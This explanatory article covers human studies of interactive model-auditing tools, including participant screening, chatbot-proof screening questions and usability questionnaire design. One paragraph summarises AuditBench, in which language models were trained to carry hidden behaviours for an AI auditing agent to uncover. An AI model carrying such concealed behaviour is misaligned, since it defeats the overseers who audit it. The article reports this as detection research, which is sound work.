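# Human studies of interactive model-auditing tools: screening participants, usability ratings and what the ratings can show

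## What does a human study of a model-auditing tool consist of?

A model-auditing tool is software that a person uses to inspect a machine-learning model's behaviour for failures or unexpected patterns. The model may label photographs, score loan applications or answer questions in writing. Because it learned its task from data, a developer can't tell much about where it will go wrong by reading its code, so someone has to probe it. Researchers who build these tools usually test them in a human study. They recruit participants (often about ten to forty), give them the tool and a task, count what the participants find, and ask what they thought of the tool.

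Some model-auditing tools help a person search for inputs that make a model fail. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents one such tool, AdaVision, for models that interpret images. Other tools group a model's existing errors by features they seem to share, although, according to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), there has been little testing of whether people can make sense of such groups. Others make evaluation results readable. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard built for a bank where answering a reviewer's question about a single score had meant scanning a 209-line log.

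*Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) reviews six tools that let users look for discrimination in automated decisions without writing code. With FairVis, for example, someone auditing an income-prediction model can select sex and race, see the error rates for every combination, and find that the model misses high earners more often among Black women than among women or Black people overall. Lenders and Calders also complain that developers build many such tools in isolation from the people who might use them.

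That matters because a tool can work technically and still not help its user understand the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed people line charts with a highlighted region meant to mark the part that had decided a simulated AI's classification. Because they had made the data themselves, they knew which part that was and could highlight it exactly. The 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting then predicted the AI's answers on new charts with an average accuracy of 0.69, where guessing would give 0.50. Some of them did very well, while others stayed near chance.

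Something similar happens when the auditor is an AI. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and gave an AI agent various tools for uncovering them. Some tools that surfaced good evidence when tested alone did not help the agent, and one lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The researchers attribute this gap to agents under-using a tool, failing to separate signal from noise, or failing to turn evidence into a hypothesis. People might fail in the same ways, but an experiment on agents can't establish that they do.

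### A session from start to finish

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) reports a fairly typical study of an auditing tool. The tool's users check the explanations that a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures) gives for its answers, and the scores that other software assigns to those explanations.

A study starts with screening, the questions or tests that decide who may take part. Hossain and colleagues wanted people with experience of developing or evaluating machine-learning models, and ended up with 16 participants, 12 of them PhD students. Baer and colleagues screened with a test, giving every volunteer a comprehension check on the instructions and turning away anyone who failed it twice. Before any of the work begins, the researchers explain what will happen and what they will record, and the participant consents or leaves.

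Participants then receive a tutorial. In the *ExCritique* study, a moderator explained the automated scores with examples, demonstrated the interface for about five minutes, and let participants try it and ask questions until they felt comfortable. The tutorial affects the rest of the study because, with too little training, the timed task mostly measures how quickly people learn an unfamiliar interface. One participant said afterwards that it had taken some time to work out how to find the problematic examples, but that it was pretty easy from then on.

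Participants played a developer vetting a model before release and had ten minutes to identify as many bad explanations or doubtful scores as they could. They thought aloud, saying what they were looking at and why, while the moderator noted each issue they raised. Afterward, they immediately filled out a questionnaire that combined statements written for this study with two standard instruments for usability and workload, the System Usability Scale and the NASA Task Load Index. They then repeated the whole sequence with a second tool and finished with an interview about which tool they preferred and when they would use it. The whole session took 60 to 75 minutes, and participants were paid $25 an hour.

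Researchers interview participants to find out why a study's numbers came out as they did. *MUSE* (2026), on a tool for steering AI systems that do data analysis, lists the questions its participants answered after each condition. These include how they had diagnosed the problem when a result looked suspicious and how they had verified that the final result was correct. If a participant has no good answer to the second question, researchers learn that the participant may not have checked the result properly, which a rating of 6 out of 7 would not show.

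Not every study follows this pattern. For *CLEAR* (2025), a tool for analysing a language model's errors, 12 people got a brief overview and step-by-step instructions and then filled in a questionnaire. This takes little effort and collects opinions. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) had people inside their company explore their own models with an early version while thinking aloud, then use it in their daily jobs for two to three weeks before an interview. The longer period can show whether people keep using the tool, which a one-hour session can't.

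### Comparing one tool with another

Most studies include a baseline, often a plainer version of the tool or whatever people already use, because a result like "people found 2.4 problems in ten minutes" means little without a comparison. Hossain and colleagues' baseline was a spreadsheet-style interface with the same pictures, explanations and scores but without the interactive filtering.

In a within-subjects design, each participant uses every tool in the comparison. Here, all 16 people worked with both ExCritique and the spreadsheet. The study compares each person's results with one tool to their own results with the other, so differences in skill largely cancel out, which helps a lot with 16 people.

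The drawback is that people get better at the task or get tired from one round to the next. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means varying the order of conditions across participants so that order does not favour one tool. For example, half the people start with ExCritique and half with the spreadsheet. Hossain and colleagues also counterbalanced the sets of pictures, because a person's first search for problems in a set would affect a second search of the same pictures.

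In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one of the tools. Baer and colleagues divided 200 people among four groups, each of which saw highlighting of a different accuracy. A within-subjects design would have been a poor choice for this study, because a participant who worked out the AI's rule from accurate highlighting would still know it when the highlighting got worse. But a between-subjects design doesn't cancel out differences in skill between participants, so the groups have to be large. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people in each group, several times what most tool studies have in total.

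### What a rating is

Much of the questionnaire consists of Likert items. A Likert item is a statement that participants rate on an ordered set of responses, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For example, participants might rate the statement "I learned to use this tool quickly" by choosing one of seven responses. A Likert scale combines several items meant to measure one thing into a single score, such as by adding up the ratings of four statements about learning the tool.

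People often call a single question with five possible answers "a five-point Likert scale". Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, call the set of answers a response format and keep "scale" for the set of items. The distinction matters because a participant may misread one item or answer it carelessly, and such errors tend to average out over several items. A single item may also cover only one aspect of what is being measured. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for anything complex. In four years of papers from a human-robot interaction conference, they judged that only 3 of 110 had both designed and tested their Likert scales properly.

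A construct is the quality a questionnaire is meant to measure. One example is ease of learning, which is how little time and effort a new user needs before they can use a tool. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so measuring one can go wrong in two ways.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results, across items or across occasions. If someone fills in the same questionnaire on Monday and on Friday without using the tool in between, the two scores should be close. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is claimed to measure. The questionnaire item "The interface looks modern" might get very consistent answers from everyone and still be a bad measure of ease of learning. A reliable measure is therefore not necessarily valid, and in small tool studies reliability is easier to check than validity.

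### What people found, how they worked, what they said

A human study of a model-auditing tool produces three kinds of outcome, and treating one as another causes a good deal of confusion. The first is what participants found, such as failures, bugs and correct answers. The second is how they worked, including the time they took, the examples they opened and the features they used. The third is what they said about the tool in ratings and interviews.

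This division into three outcomes roughly follows the international standard on usability. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which people reach their goals, efficiency is the resources they use relative to the results, and satisfaction is how far their responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. The match isn't exact. For instance, effectiveness includes accuracy, so a count of the problems people flagged doesn't fully measure it until someone checks whether the problems are real.

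A measure's category depends on where the data came from, whatever the topic. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), the researchers counted the issues that participants detected and also had them rate error detection on a seven-point item. Both measures concern finding errors, but only the count belongs under what people found, because the rating is an opinion.

The *ExCritique* results show why these measures are worth keeping separate. Participants flagged more potential issues with the new tool than with the spreadsheet, 2.44 on average against 1.69. They opened about as many examples with each (6.25 and 5.56, a difference that chance could easily produce). The spreadsheet scored slightly higher on the System Usability Scale, at 72.50 against 69.69, so the usability scores alone give no reason to prefer ExCritique. Several participants also found its map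 of the data cluttered, which the issue counts don't show. The counts themselves need care because they reflect participants' own judgements, which Hossain and colleagues say nobody verified independently.

The process data can also be used to check the researchers' account of how people used each tool. Hossain and colleagues suggest that people using the spreadsheet jumped around and so covered more examples, while those using ExCritique picked promising ones and stayed with them. The averages don't really support the claim about coverage, since if anything people opened slightly more examples with ExCritique.

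Participants' opinions can also show no difference when their performance differs. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations with empty, placebo-like ones and with no explanation. The actionable explanations significantly improved people's scores on the task, but the closing survey showed no significant differences between the groups.

Studies often measure how people worked by how long they took, but a person can be quick and wrong. In a study with 14 participants, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a tool for checking the work of AI agents that browse the web, and reported the savings in time and perceived effort among correctly completed tasks. This avoids counting fast failures as time saved, but it also leaves failures out of the comparison, so readers need the success rates alongside the times.

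### A full example: the AdaVision study

AdaVision works in rounds. The user types a short description, such as "stop sign", and the software fetches matching pictures from a collection of five billion and runs the model under test on them. The user marks a few results as pass, fail or off-topic. The software then searches for pictures that match the description and resemble the ones that failed, so the search moves towards pictures the model gets wrong. Small classifiers, retrained after each round, predict which new pictures are failures and put those first. The language model GPT-3 suggests more descriptions to try.

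Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people from universities and industry who had taken at least one graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing. Sixteen tested an image classifier on bananas or brooms, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles or stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model on scenes that a visually impaired person might encounter in a kitchen or an elementary school.

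Each participant had one 60-minute video call. It began with a five-minute introductory video, instructions on what counts as a failure, and ten minutes of practice on a category not used later, such as wine bottles. Two test rounds of 15 to 20 minutes followed, then an exit survey and a $25 gift card. Participants used the full version of AdaVision in one round and, in the other, a baseline version without the adaptive search, automatic labelling or suggested topics. The design was within-subjects, meaning that everyone did both rounds, with a different category in each round and the order randomised.

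This baseline is demanding because participants in that round could still search billions of images by typing and immediately see how the model did on them. Any difference therefore comes from the adaptive features, not the search engine. But all three features were turned off together, so the results can't show which of them caused it.

| Result | Full AdaVision | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
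| Failures per person | close to twice the baseline | – | Found |
| People who found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 | Found |
| People who found two or more bugs | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 | Found |
| Difficulty of finding bugs, out of 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 | Said |
| Could not have found these bugs with their existing tools | 84.6% (asked once, after both rounds) | – | Said |
| Found the suggested topics helpful | 24 of the 34 who used them | switched off | Said |

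Participants found more failures in the second round on all three tasks, with effect sizes (d) of 0.588 for classification, 0.882 for detection and 0.967 for captioning. Judging by the test statistics in the paper's appendix, d here is the average gain between rounds divided by how much that gain varied from person to person. All three effects are moderate to large, and the largest comes from the group of eight.

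This is the strongest evidence in the study, with two qualifications. First, participants decided for themselves whether each picture was a failure, following written rules. Gao and colleagues describe no second check on those labels, though they did test some of the resulting topics on new pictures in a separate comparison with automatic error grouping. Second, the paper defines a bug as a topic on which the model fails far more often than it does in general, but in the sessions a topic counted as a bug once the participant had collected eight or ten failures in it. A patient user could find that many failures even on a topic where the model usually succeeds.

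For each round, participants rated how difficult it was to find bugs by choosing one of five answers to a single question. The appendix calls this a Likert scale, but in the terms used above it is a single item. Gao and colleagues describe the result as "cognitive difficulty", which the question's wording doesn't fully support. Someone who found a dozen failures in one round and four in the other would probably rate the round with four as harder, regardless of how much mental effort each took. The ratings may therefore partly repeat the failure counts and shouldn't count as wholly separate evidence.

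The 84.6% needs the most careful interpretation because it reflects participants' opinions about other tools, and no participant tried another tool during the session. The survey asked how useful "the web tool" had been for finding bugs and offered only two answers, that the person could have found these bugs with the error-analysis tools they already had or that they could not. There was no middle option and no option for people who had no such tools. "The web tool" could also be read to include the baseline round.

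Gao and colleagues don't state how many people answered. It can't have been all 40, because 33 of 40 is 82.5% and 34 of 40 is 85%, but 33 of 39 rounds to the reported 84.6%. If 33 of 39 is right, at least five of the 33 who said they could not otherwise have found "these bugs" had not reached the study's threshold for a bug in their AdaVision round. They may well have been thinking of smaller clusters of failures. Either way, the figure measures how participants compared AdaVision with their memory of other software.

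The table includes no measure of how people worked. The researchers fixed the time, so it can't be used as one, and the paper doesn't report how many topics people opened or how many pictures they labelled per failure. The number who used the suggested topics comes from the survey, not from a log. It is therefore unclear whether people found more failures because they searched more cleverly or because the software put likelier failures at the top of the screen. The difference may not matter much to a developer who only wants to find bugs, but it matters to anyone deciding which feature to keep.

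These models date from 2022, and their particular bugs are now of historical interest. Tools in 2026 more often deal with language models and the agents built on them. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool for finding errors in a model's written reasoning, and *DECODE* (2026) presents one for inspecting explanations of the features inside a network. *Transect* (2026) shows the record of a long agent run on a timeline. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how another such tool, Docent, helped researchers find a data leak in a collection of 21,730 agent runs. A participant in the AdaVision study could judge a photograph at a glance, but an agent run takes more work to check. In the 96 web-agent runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the agent took about 12 steps on average, and a person checking its answer had to find the roughly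 three steps that were needed to check it.

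## Who counts as a qualified participant, and how is that checked?

Participants' expertise affects what they find. Someone who has trained image classifiers knows that odd angles and backgrounds often confuse these models, and will probably try those early with any tool. The choice of participants matters even more for the newer tools, because checking an agent run takes knowledge that isn't needed to judge a photograph of a broom.

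Participants' experience also affects their ratings, because people judge a tool against the others they know. Most AdaVision participants said their existing tools could not have found the same bugs. This is a strong result if they already had good tools, but if some had only done coursework, it partly reflects how few tools they had.

Participants' expertise also limits whom the results apply to. Nine of the ten people who completed Quériaux and colleagues' bank-dashboard study were AI researchers, so the study provides no positive evidence about the compliance and risk staff the bank built the dashboard for.

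### Qualified in what?

A person can have machine-learning skill, knowledge of the application area or auditing experience without having the other two. For a model that scores loan applications, a loan officer can tell when a rejected applicant was ordinary but may not know what a false-positive rate is, while a machine-learning engineer knows the term but may not notice anything odd about the applicant. Both may have no experience of searching for failures systematically, which means guessing where a model is weak, testing the guess on fresh cases and continuing past the first striking example.

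Tool studies mostly screen participants for machine-learning skill. For instance, the AdaVision participants who tested image captions weren't required to know what a visually impaired person wants from a caption. This probably made little difference when a caption was plainly wrong, but it could matter when a caption was accurate but useless.

Some studies require participants who lack a particular expertise. Myers, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *A Game-Based Approach for Helping Designers Learn Machine Learning Concepts*, recruited 21 designers with no formal machine-learning education to see how such people learn. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) used 71 students from one course to represent ordinary users who audit AI without specialist training. Researchers therefore have to decide what they want to claim, and about whom, before setting entry criteria.

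### Credentials, self-ratings and tests

The easiest thing to check is a credential, such as a job title or a degree. *DIVINE* (2021), on a method for finding the training examples that most influence a model, recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, and required them to have computer-science experience and a bachelor's degree. Many people who meet both conditions have never trained a model.

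Asking about years of experience and courses taken is just as quick and a bit more informative. For a self-rating, participants judge how experienced they are. In a short knowledge test they have to demonstrate it, though they may look up the answers. A work sample, such as a small auditing task, comes closest to the skill needed for the study, but it takes up everyone's time. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), in *Do you really code?*, describe a team that first gave app developers a short programming task, then switched to five multiple-choice questions after complaints about how long the task took.

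Software engineering researchers have measured programmers' experience in several ways, often without much explanation. Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues reviewed 161 papers on experiments with programmers in *Measuring Programming Experience* (2012). Forty-seven used years of experience, 19 used education, 12 used self-ratings and only three used a pretest. In another 39, the researchers claimed to have measured experience but didn't explain how, and 45 papers didn't mention it.

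Feigenspan and colleagues then compared the measures by giving 128 students at three German universities a questionnaire, followed by 40 minutes of work on ten tasks. In most tasks, students had to work out what a piece of Java code would print. For each question, the researchers calculated a rank correlation with the number of tasks solved, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was highest for a self-rating from 1 to 10, at 0.54, although only 70 students answered that question because of a technical fault. It was 0.40 for students' comparisons of themselves with classmates and 0.36 for years of programming. The correlation for the number of programming courses was 0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

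These correlations are useful but not very high. The best combination of questions that Feigenspan and colleagues found, which left out the 1-to-10 rating because of missing answers, explained about 24% of the variation in scores. One explanation for the weak result for courses is that students at the same stage have mostly taken the same ones. The researchers guessed that years and education would predict more among experienced programmers.

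Later evidence doesn't really support that guess. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (Peitek, Bergum and colleagues, 2022) measured correct answers per minute on code-reading tasks for 37 people, ranging from first-year students to a programmer with 30 years in industry. The usual experience measures predicted this poorly, while self-ratings and signs of eagerness to learn predicted it fairly well. Twenty-seven of the 37 were still students, so this isn't a proper test of professionals. But Danilova and colleagues cite an experiment with 65 professional developers in which the link between experience and skill was strongest in the first year and had disappeared after about four. Asking for a year of experience may therefore be sensible, but preferring ten years to five probably achieves little.

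Self-ratings may be less reliable when they decide who gets into a paid study. The students whom Feigenspan and colleagues tested got their course credit whatever they answered, but people who want to enter a paid study can overstate or understate their skill to qualify. Four entrants to *PatchLens* (2026), which was meant for people with no formal AI background, changed their answers until the screener admitted them.

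### What happened when researchers tested the claim to be a programmer

Danilova and colleagues had seen in an earlier survey that self-reported skill can be very unreliable. A recruitment service supplied 129 people who said they could program, but only 33 of them could work out that a few lines of code printed "hello world" backwards.

Researchers wrote 16 multiple-choice questions to identify programmers and tested them on 249 people. Fifty were programmers whose background the researchers could verify. A hundred came from groups expected to be non-programmers, but 35 of these reported some programming experience, so the results probably slightly understate how well the questions work. Another 52 came from Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs, and listed programming in their profiles. The last 47, who had not claimed to program, acted as attackers. They received €2 plus another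 €2 for each correct answer to eight of the questions, and could use any means to find the answers.

| Question | Verified programmers | Non-programmers | Self-declared programmers | Paid attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which website do you use most for programming help? | 100% | 6% | 58% | 62% |
| What is a recursive function? | 100% | 30% | 79% | 77% |
| What is the parameter of this function? | 100% | 13% | 63% | 28% |
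| What does this short program return? | 94% | 7% | 46% | 26% |
| Which of these lesser-known languages have you used? (all but one invented) | 98% | 91% | 96% | 85% |

Of the self-declared programmers, 42% got fewer answers right than the lowest-scoring verified programmer. Some of them may have been honest, since Danilova and colleagues point out that people who use Excel or edit websites may think of that as programming. "Experience with AI" is at least as vague, because it could mean training models or chatting with one.

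The attackers did well on definitions, which they could look up, and badly on questions about a specific piece of code. Time limits helped screen out attackers on the definition questions. A 30-second limit on the recursion question would have removed 28 of the 36 attackers who got it right, but also four of the 50 programmers.

### Do these questions still work?

Timed programming questions mostly fail to screen out non-programmers who take them at home with a chatbot. In *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers*, Serafini, Otto and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT answered all six questions in a recommended, time-limited set. They estimated that typing in the recursion question, waiting for the answer and picking the matching option would take about 26 of the 30 seconds allowed.

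Their replacement questions used pictures. A participant saw, for example, a diagram of a data structure for a few seconds before the question and possible answers appeared, so someone cheating had little to type. They tested 28 new questions on 121 people and recommended six visual ones, reporting that a screener built from these could exclude 99.47% of non-programmers and keep 94.83% of programmers. *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* (Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 ChatGPT could also answer questions that used static pictures. In its study of 74 people, audio questions with strict time limits still worked. The visual questions lasted about two years, and chatbots can also process audio, so the audio questions may not last much longer than that.

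In *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) tested five free chatbots on the older questions in 2025. All five identified the function's parameter and answered the four definition-type questions. Three correctly reversed the text in the short program, and the other two came close enough for someone cheating to pick the right option.

They also argue that such tests turn away genuine developers. Their own unpaid survey, which closed before ChatGPT existed, had excluded 86 of 1,048 respondents for failing a coding or attention question. Three researchers reread those respondents' answers, and at least two of the three judged 74 of the 86 (86%) to be genuine developers. These judgements were subjective, and all three agreed on only 40. But the failure rate on the short-program question was 4.9%, close to the 6% among Danilova and colleagues' verified programmers,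 which is about what one would expect if nearly all respondents were genuine. Some of those who failed worked in languages that look quite different from the code in the question.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using coding questions to assess skill, and should either invite developers they know or not pay participants. One of their examples is a health survey that had collected 73 responses in seven months. After its researchers added a $5 gift card, they received 2,440 more in three days and discarded all of them.

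That advice is for anonymous surveys, and most tool studies can screen people more closely. Ryan and colleagues rate video interviews as the only common method that works against human fraud, chatbots and bots, but say they are impractical for a survey. A study with hour-long moderated sessions could add a short call, preferably before booking the session. The moderator could ask about the last model the person evaluated, what it got wrong and how they found out, and follow up on vague answers. One team that Ryan and colleagues cite interviewed eight people who had passed its screening and could use only two of the interviews.

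### From programmers to machine-learning practitioners

The programming questions themselves don't transfer well to studies of model-auditing tools. Nearly all machine-learning practitioners would pass them, but so would web developers who have never trained a model.

Danilova and colleagues' method of developing their questions can also be used for machine-learning questions. They wrote more questions than they needed, tested them on people with confirmed programming backgrounds and on people without, and recommended six of the 16. A question that used invented programming languages as a trap caught almost nobody. Researchers who write five machine-learning questions and use them untested should expect some to fail to separate qualified participants from unqualified ones.

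A good screening question would cover something that practitioners in every specialty encounter. For instance, participants might see a graph where a model's error keeps falling on its training data but rises on new data, and be asked to identify the problem, which is overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples). A question about the inner workings of language models would be worse because it would exclude people who audit credit models for a living, much as the C-style code excluded some database programmers.

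A work sample seems a more promising check of auditing experience than a quiz. Researchers could show candidates a dozen of a model's predictions, ask for a behavioural hypothesis (a claim about where or how the model fails that can be tested on new data), and then ask how they would test it. This takes perhaps five minutes, and in a live call it is much harder to use a chatbot unnoticed.

### What each filter buys and costs

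Suppose that 20% of the people who respond to an advertisement are practitioners. A self-report question admits 95% of the practitioners and 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 applicants, it therefore admits 190 of the 200 practitioners and 120 of the 800 others, so about 61% of those admitted are practitioners. The general formula for this share is

share = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b),

where p is the proportion of practitioners in the pool, a is the pass rate for practitioners and b is the pass rate for everyone else.

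The second check is a knowledge test that 90% of practitioners and 10% of others pass. If the two checks are independent within each group, so that passing the first doesn't change the likelihood of passing the second, 171 practitioners and 12 others remain, and practitioners' share rises to about 93%. The last row of the table adds a work sample, with illustrative pass rates of 80% for practitioners and 5% for others.

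| Filters used | Practitioners admitted | Others admitted | Share who are practitioners | Applicants needed for 16 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% | 16 |
| Self-report | 190 | 120 | 61% | 52 |
| Self-report and test | 171 | 12 | 93% | 88 |
| Self-report, test and work sample | 137 | 1 | over 99% | 117 |

If participants were screened by self-report alone, a study of 16 people would include about six who aren't practitioners. If the tool helped practitioners find two more failures each and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain would be about 1.2 instead of 2. Adding the knowledge test raises that average to about 1.9, which is well worth 36 more applicants. The work sample then turns away a fifth of the remaining practitioners to remove about one impostor in 15. That makes it hard to justify as a filter here, though its score might still be useful in the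 analysis.

The weakest assumption is that the self-report question and the test are independent, because people who lie on the question are also the most likely to use a chatbot on the test. If 90% of them pass as a result, the test admits 171 practitioners and 108 others. It excludes 19 real practitioners, and the share of practitioners in the sample stays at 61%.

The recruitment pool matters as much as the filters. If researchers advertise on a mailing list where 60% are practitioners, about 90% of the people they accept will be practitioners, even with the self-report question as the only filter. In a pool with few practitioners, the group that passes that question may still contain few qualified people. Of the 129 supposed programmers discussed earlier, 33 (about 26%) solved the short program. If the later pass rates of 94% for programmers and 7% for non-programmers also applied to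 them, only about 21% were programmers. Studies can also lose far more people than the table suggests. Ryan and colleagues list one that began with 680 people from Prolific and ended with 55.

### Students standing in for practitioners

Many studies, including the one by Hossain and colleagues, avoid some of these problems by recruiting mostly students, whose backgrounds are easy to verify. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 79 of the 93 valid responses came from universities and 14 from companies.

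There is a reasonable case for using students as participants. "Student" and "practitioner" are rough indicators of ability, and the groups overlap. A PhD student in machine learning may build and test models every day, and 14 of the 27 students whom Peitek and colleagues tested also had jobs as programmers. Students with similar training differ less from each other, which makes a tool's effect easier to see in a small sample. They seem most suitable when the tool is quick to learn, the task needs basic skills and the study compares two tools. But they can be hard to recruit. Danilova and colleagues mention a study that offered €100 and recruited 40 of 1,600 computer-science students.

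The argument against using students as participants is that auditing a model at work involves more than finding failures. A practitioner usually audits a familiar model on familiar data, against a deadline, and then has to persuade colleagues to fix what they found. A student who has never done this can find failures in a test model but can't say much about whether a tool would fit into such a job, or which failures a company would delay a release for. Students are also similar to one another, which makes them convenient to study but narrows the range of people to whom the result applies.

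A study of students can give decent evidence that a tool helps people with some machine-learning training find more failures than a baseline does. It gives much weaker evidence that practitioners would adopt the tool. The improvement may also be smaller for experienced auditors, because they might do better than students with the baseline.

### Using expertise in the analysis

Participants who pass the same screening still differ a lot, and researchers can use those differences to see whom the tool helps. The benefit varies from person to person even in a within-subjects design. If a tool doubled what novices find but slowed experts down, the average gain could still be sizable, and researchers would notice the split only by plotting each person's gain against a measure of expertise. With 16 participants, such a plot can suggest a pattern to test in a later study but can rarely establish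 one.

In a between-subjects design, one group may get the better auditors by chance. If researchers randomly split eight experts and eight novices into two groups of eight, there is about a 13% chance that one group gets at least six of the experts. They can prevent this by ranking people on the screening score, pairing neighbours and tossing a coin to decide which member of each pair joins which group.

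Peitek and colleagues suggest grouping programmers by measured performance instead of years of experience. In a tool study, the measure could be a short practice task that everyone does before seeing either tool. The score from the baseline round is a poor substitute when the outcome is the gain over that same baseline. Someone who was unlucky in the baseline round will tend to do better in the other one, so the tool will appear to help weak auditors most even if it helps everyone equally. If there is no time for a practice task, researchers can use the 1-to-10 self-rating, which takes a few seconds. Feigenspan and colleagues suggest adding the comparison with peers as a check on it. Researchers should collect these ratings after admitting people, when nobody has a reason to inflate them.

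## How is a usability questionnaire written and scored?

To write a usability questionnaire, researchers choose a construct to measure, write statements about it, choose the response options and decide how to score the answers. The wording matters most, because scoring can't correct for a statement that half the participants misread.

Suppose the construct is ease of learning. It involves both time and effort, so each needs a statement, such as "I learned to use this tool quickly" and "Learning this tool took little effort". Two more might cover how much help people needed and whether they could work out what to do next. Participants rate all four from 1 to 5, and the researcher adds the ratings to get a score from 4 to 20. (Statisticians disagree about whether it is legitimate to add or average such ratings, but most tool studies do it.)

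No statistical test can show how well those four statements cover ease of learning. Lewis (2018), in *The System Usability Scale*, calls this coverage content validity and explains that assessing it requires judgement about where the statements came from, such as domain experts or earlier questionnaires.

Researchers can test whether a statement separates good software from bad. John Brooke did this in the 1980s when he developed the System Usability Scale (SUS), now the most widely used usability questionnaire. He wrote 50 statements and had 20 colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation use two programs, one fairly easy and the other quite difficult. He kept the ten statements that best distinguished the two. The makers of an auditing tool could test their own statements by having a few people rate both the tool and a deliberately clumsy version of it.

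### Common faults in wording

| Fault | Faulty item | Repaired item |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions in one | "The tool and its charts are easy to learn" | "I learned to use the filters quickly" and, separately, "I learned to read the charts quickly" |
| Leading wording | "How much did the powerful search help you?" | "How did the search affect your work?" (made it much harder … much easier) |
| Vague term | "The tool helps me validate the results" | "The tool showed me how much data was behind each chart" |
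| Agreement bias | "The tool was easy to learn" (strongly disagree … strongly agree) | "How difficult or easy was it to learn the tool?" (very difficult … very easy) |
| Unlabelled points | "Rate how easy the tool was to learn, from 1 to 5" | The same question with the options "very difficult", "difficult", "neither", "easy" and "very easy" |

Questions that cover two things at once are common in tool studies. In *MultiCaM-Vis* (2023), Dilawer and Humayoun tested a tool for inspecting an image classifier with 1,000 categories, and 12 students gave "Easy to learn tool and visualizations" an average of 4.16 out of 5. A student who found the tool easy to learn but the visualizations hard could not report both with one rating. Items adapted from established questionnaires can have the same problem. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), one trust item combines confidence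 in a model with the feeling that it works well.

An experiment that Lewis describes shows how much wording can matter. Sixty-two people at a usability conference rated the same website, some with the normal SUS and others with statements rewritten to be extreme, such as one about needing a "permanent hot-line to the help desk". Few people agreed with the extreme statements, so the website's score fell when they were all positive and rose when they were all negative.

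Vague terms in a questionnaire are hard to spot because the researcher knows what they mean. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) tested a tool that shows how several features of a case combine to affect a model's prediction. Five machine-learning experts used the tool and then answered the researchers' own questions, mostly positively. The only negative feedback was about whether the tool helps validate displayed results. The researchers meant the features that help people decide how far to trust a chart, but some participants thought the question was about validating the model, a standard task in machine learning.

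Kleinau and colleagues found this out by discussing the answers with participants. With only the ratings, they might well have concluded that the trust features needed work. It takes less work to find this out before the study, by asking two or three people from the target group to explain each item in their own words.

Participants can also confuse the tool with its subject. *OnlineProver* (2025), on a tool for teaching formal proofs, reports SUS ratings from 55 students. It suggests that some students may have read the item about needing to learn a lot of things first as a question about logic. *ATMSeer* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for steering automated machine learning, in which software tries out many models by itself. One participant disagreed that the tool was easy to use, explaining that they couldn't remember what every hyperparameter (a setting of a learning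 algorithm) meant. A separate item about whether participants understood the machine-learning terms would help researchers tell a confusing tool from an unfamiliar subject.

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Putting the construct in the response options, as in the repaired item above, avoids this bias because respondents have no statement to agree with.

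Leaving points on a rating scale unlabelled is a smaller fault. Participants in the *Notrix* (2026) study of a tool for comparing machine-learning projects rated statements from 1 to 7, with labels only at the two ends, so each person had to decide what a 5 meant. The standard SUS also has labels only at its ends. Researchers should label every point of a new item but leave the SUS as it is, because the scores they will compare their own with came from the standard form.

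### How many response points?

Most questionnaires use five or seven points. According to *SemTUI* (2022), the questionnaire it used has seven because this makes people less likely to choose the neutral middle. Seven points also leave more room to distinguish between ratings when everybody is fairly positive. Dilawer and Humayoun's 12 participants rated ten items on a five-point scale, and none of the 120 ratings was below 3, so the scale effectively had three points.

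A rating scale with an even number of points has no neutral answer, which forces people with no opinion to invent one. With an odd number, people may choose the middle because they never used the feature. A separate "did not use" option solves this, and would matter in a study like AdaVision's, where six of the 40 participants didn't use the suggested topics.

### The standard instruments

| Instrument | What it measures | Items | When people usually answer |
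|---|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale | Perceived usability | 10 | After finishing with a tool |
| Davis's scales | Perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use | 6 for each | After finishing with a tool |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Workload | 6 | After a task or a tool |
| Single Ease Question | Difficulty of one task | 1 | After each task |

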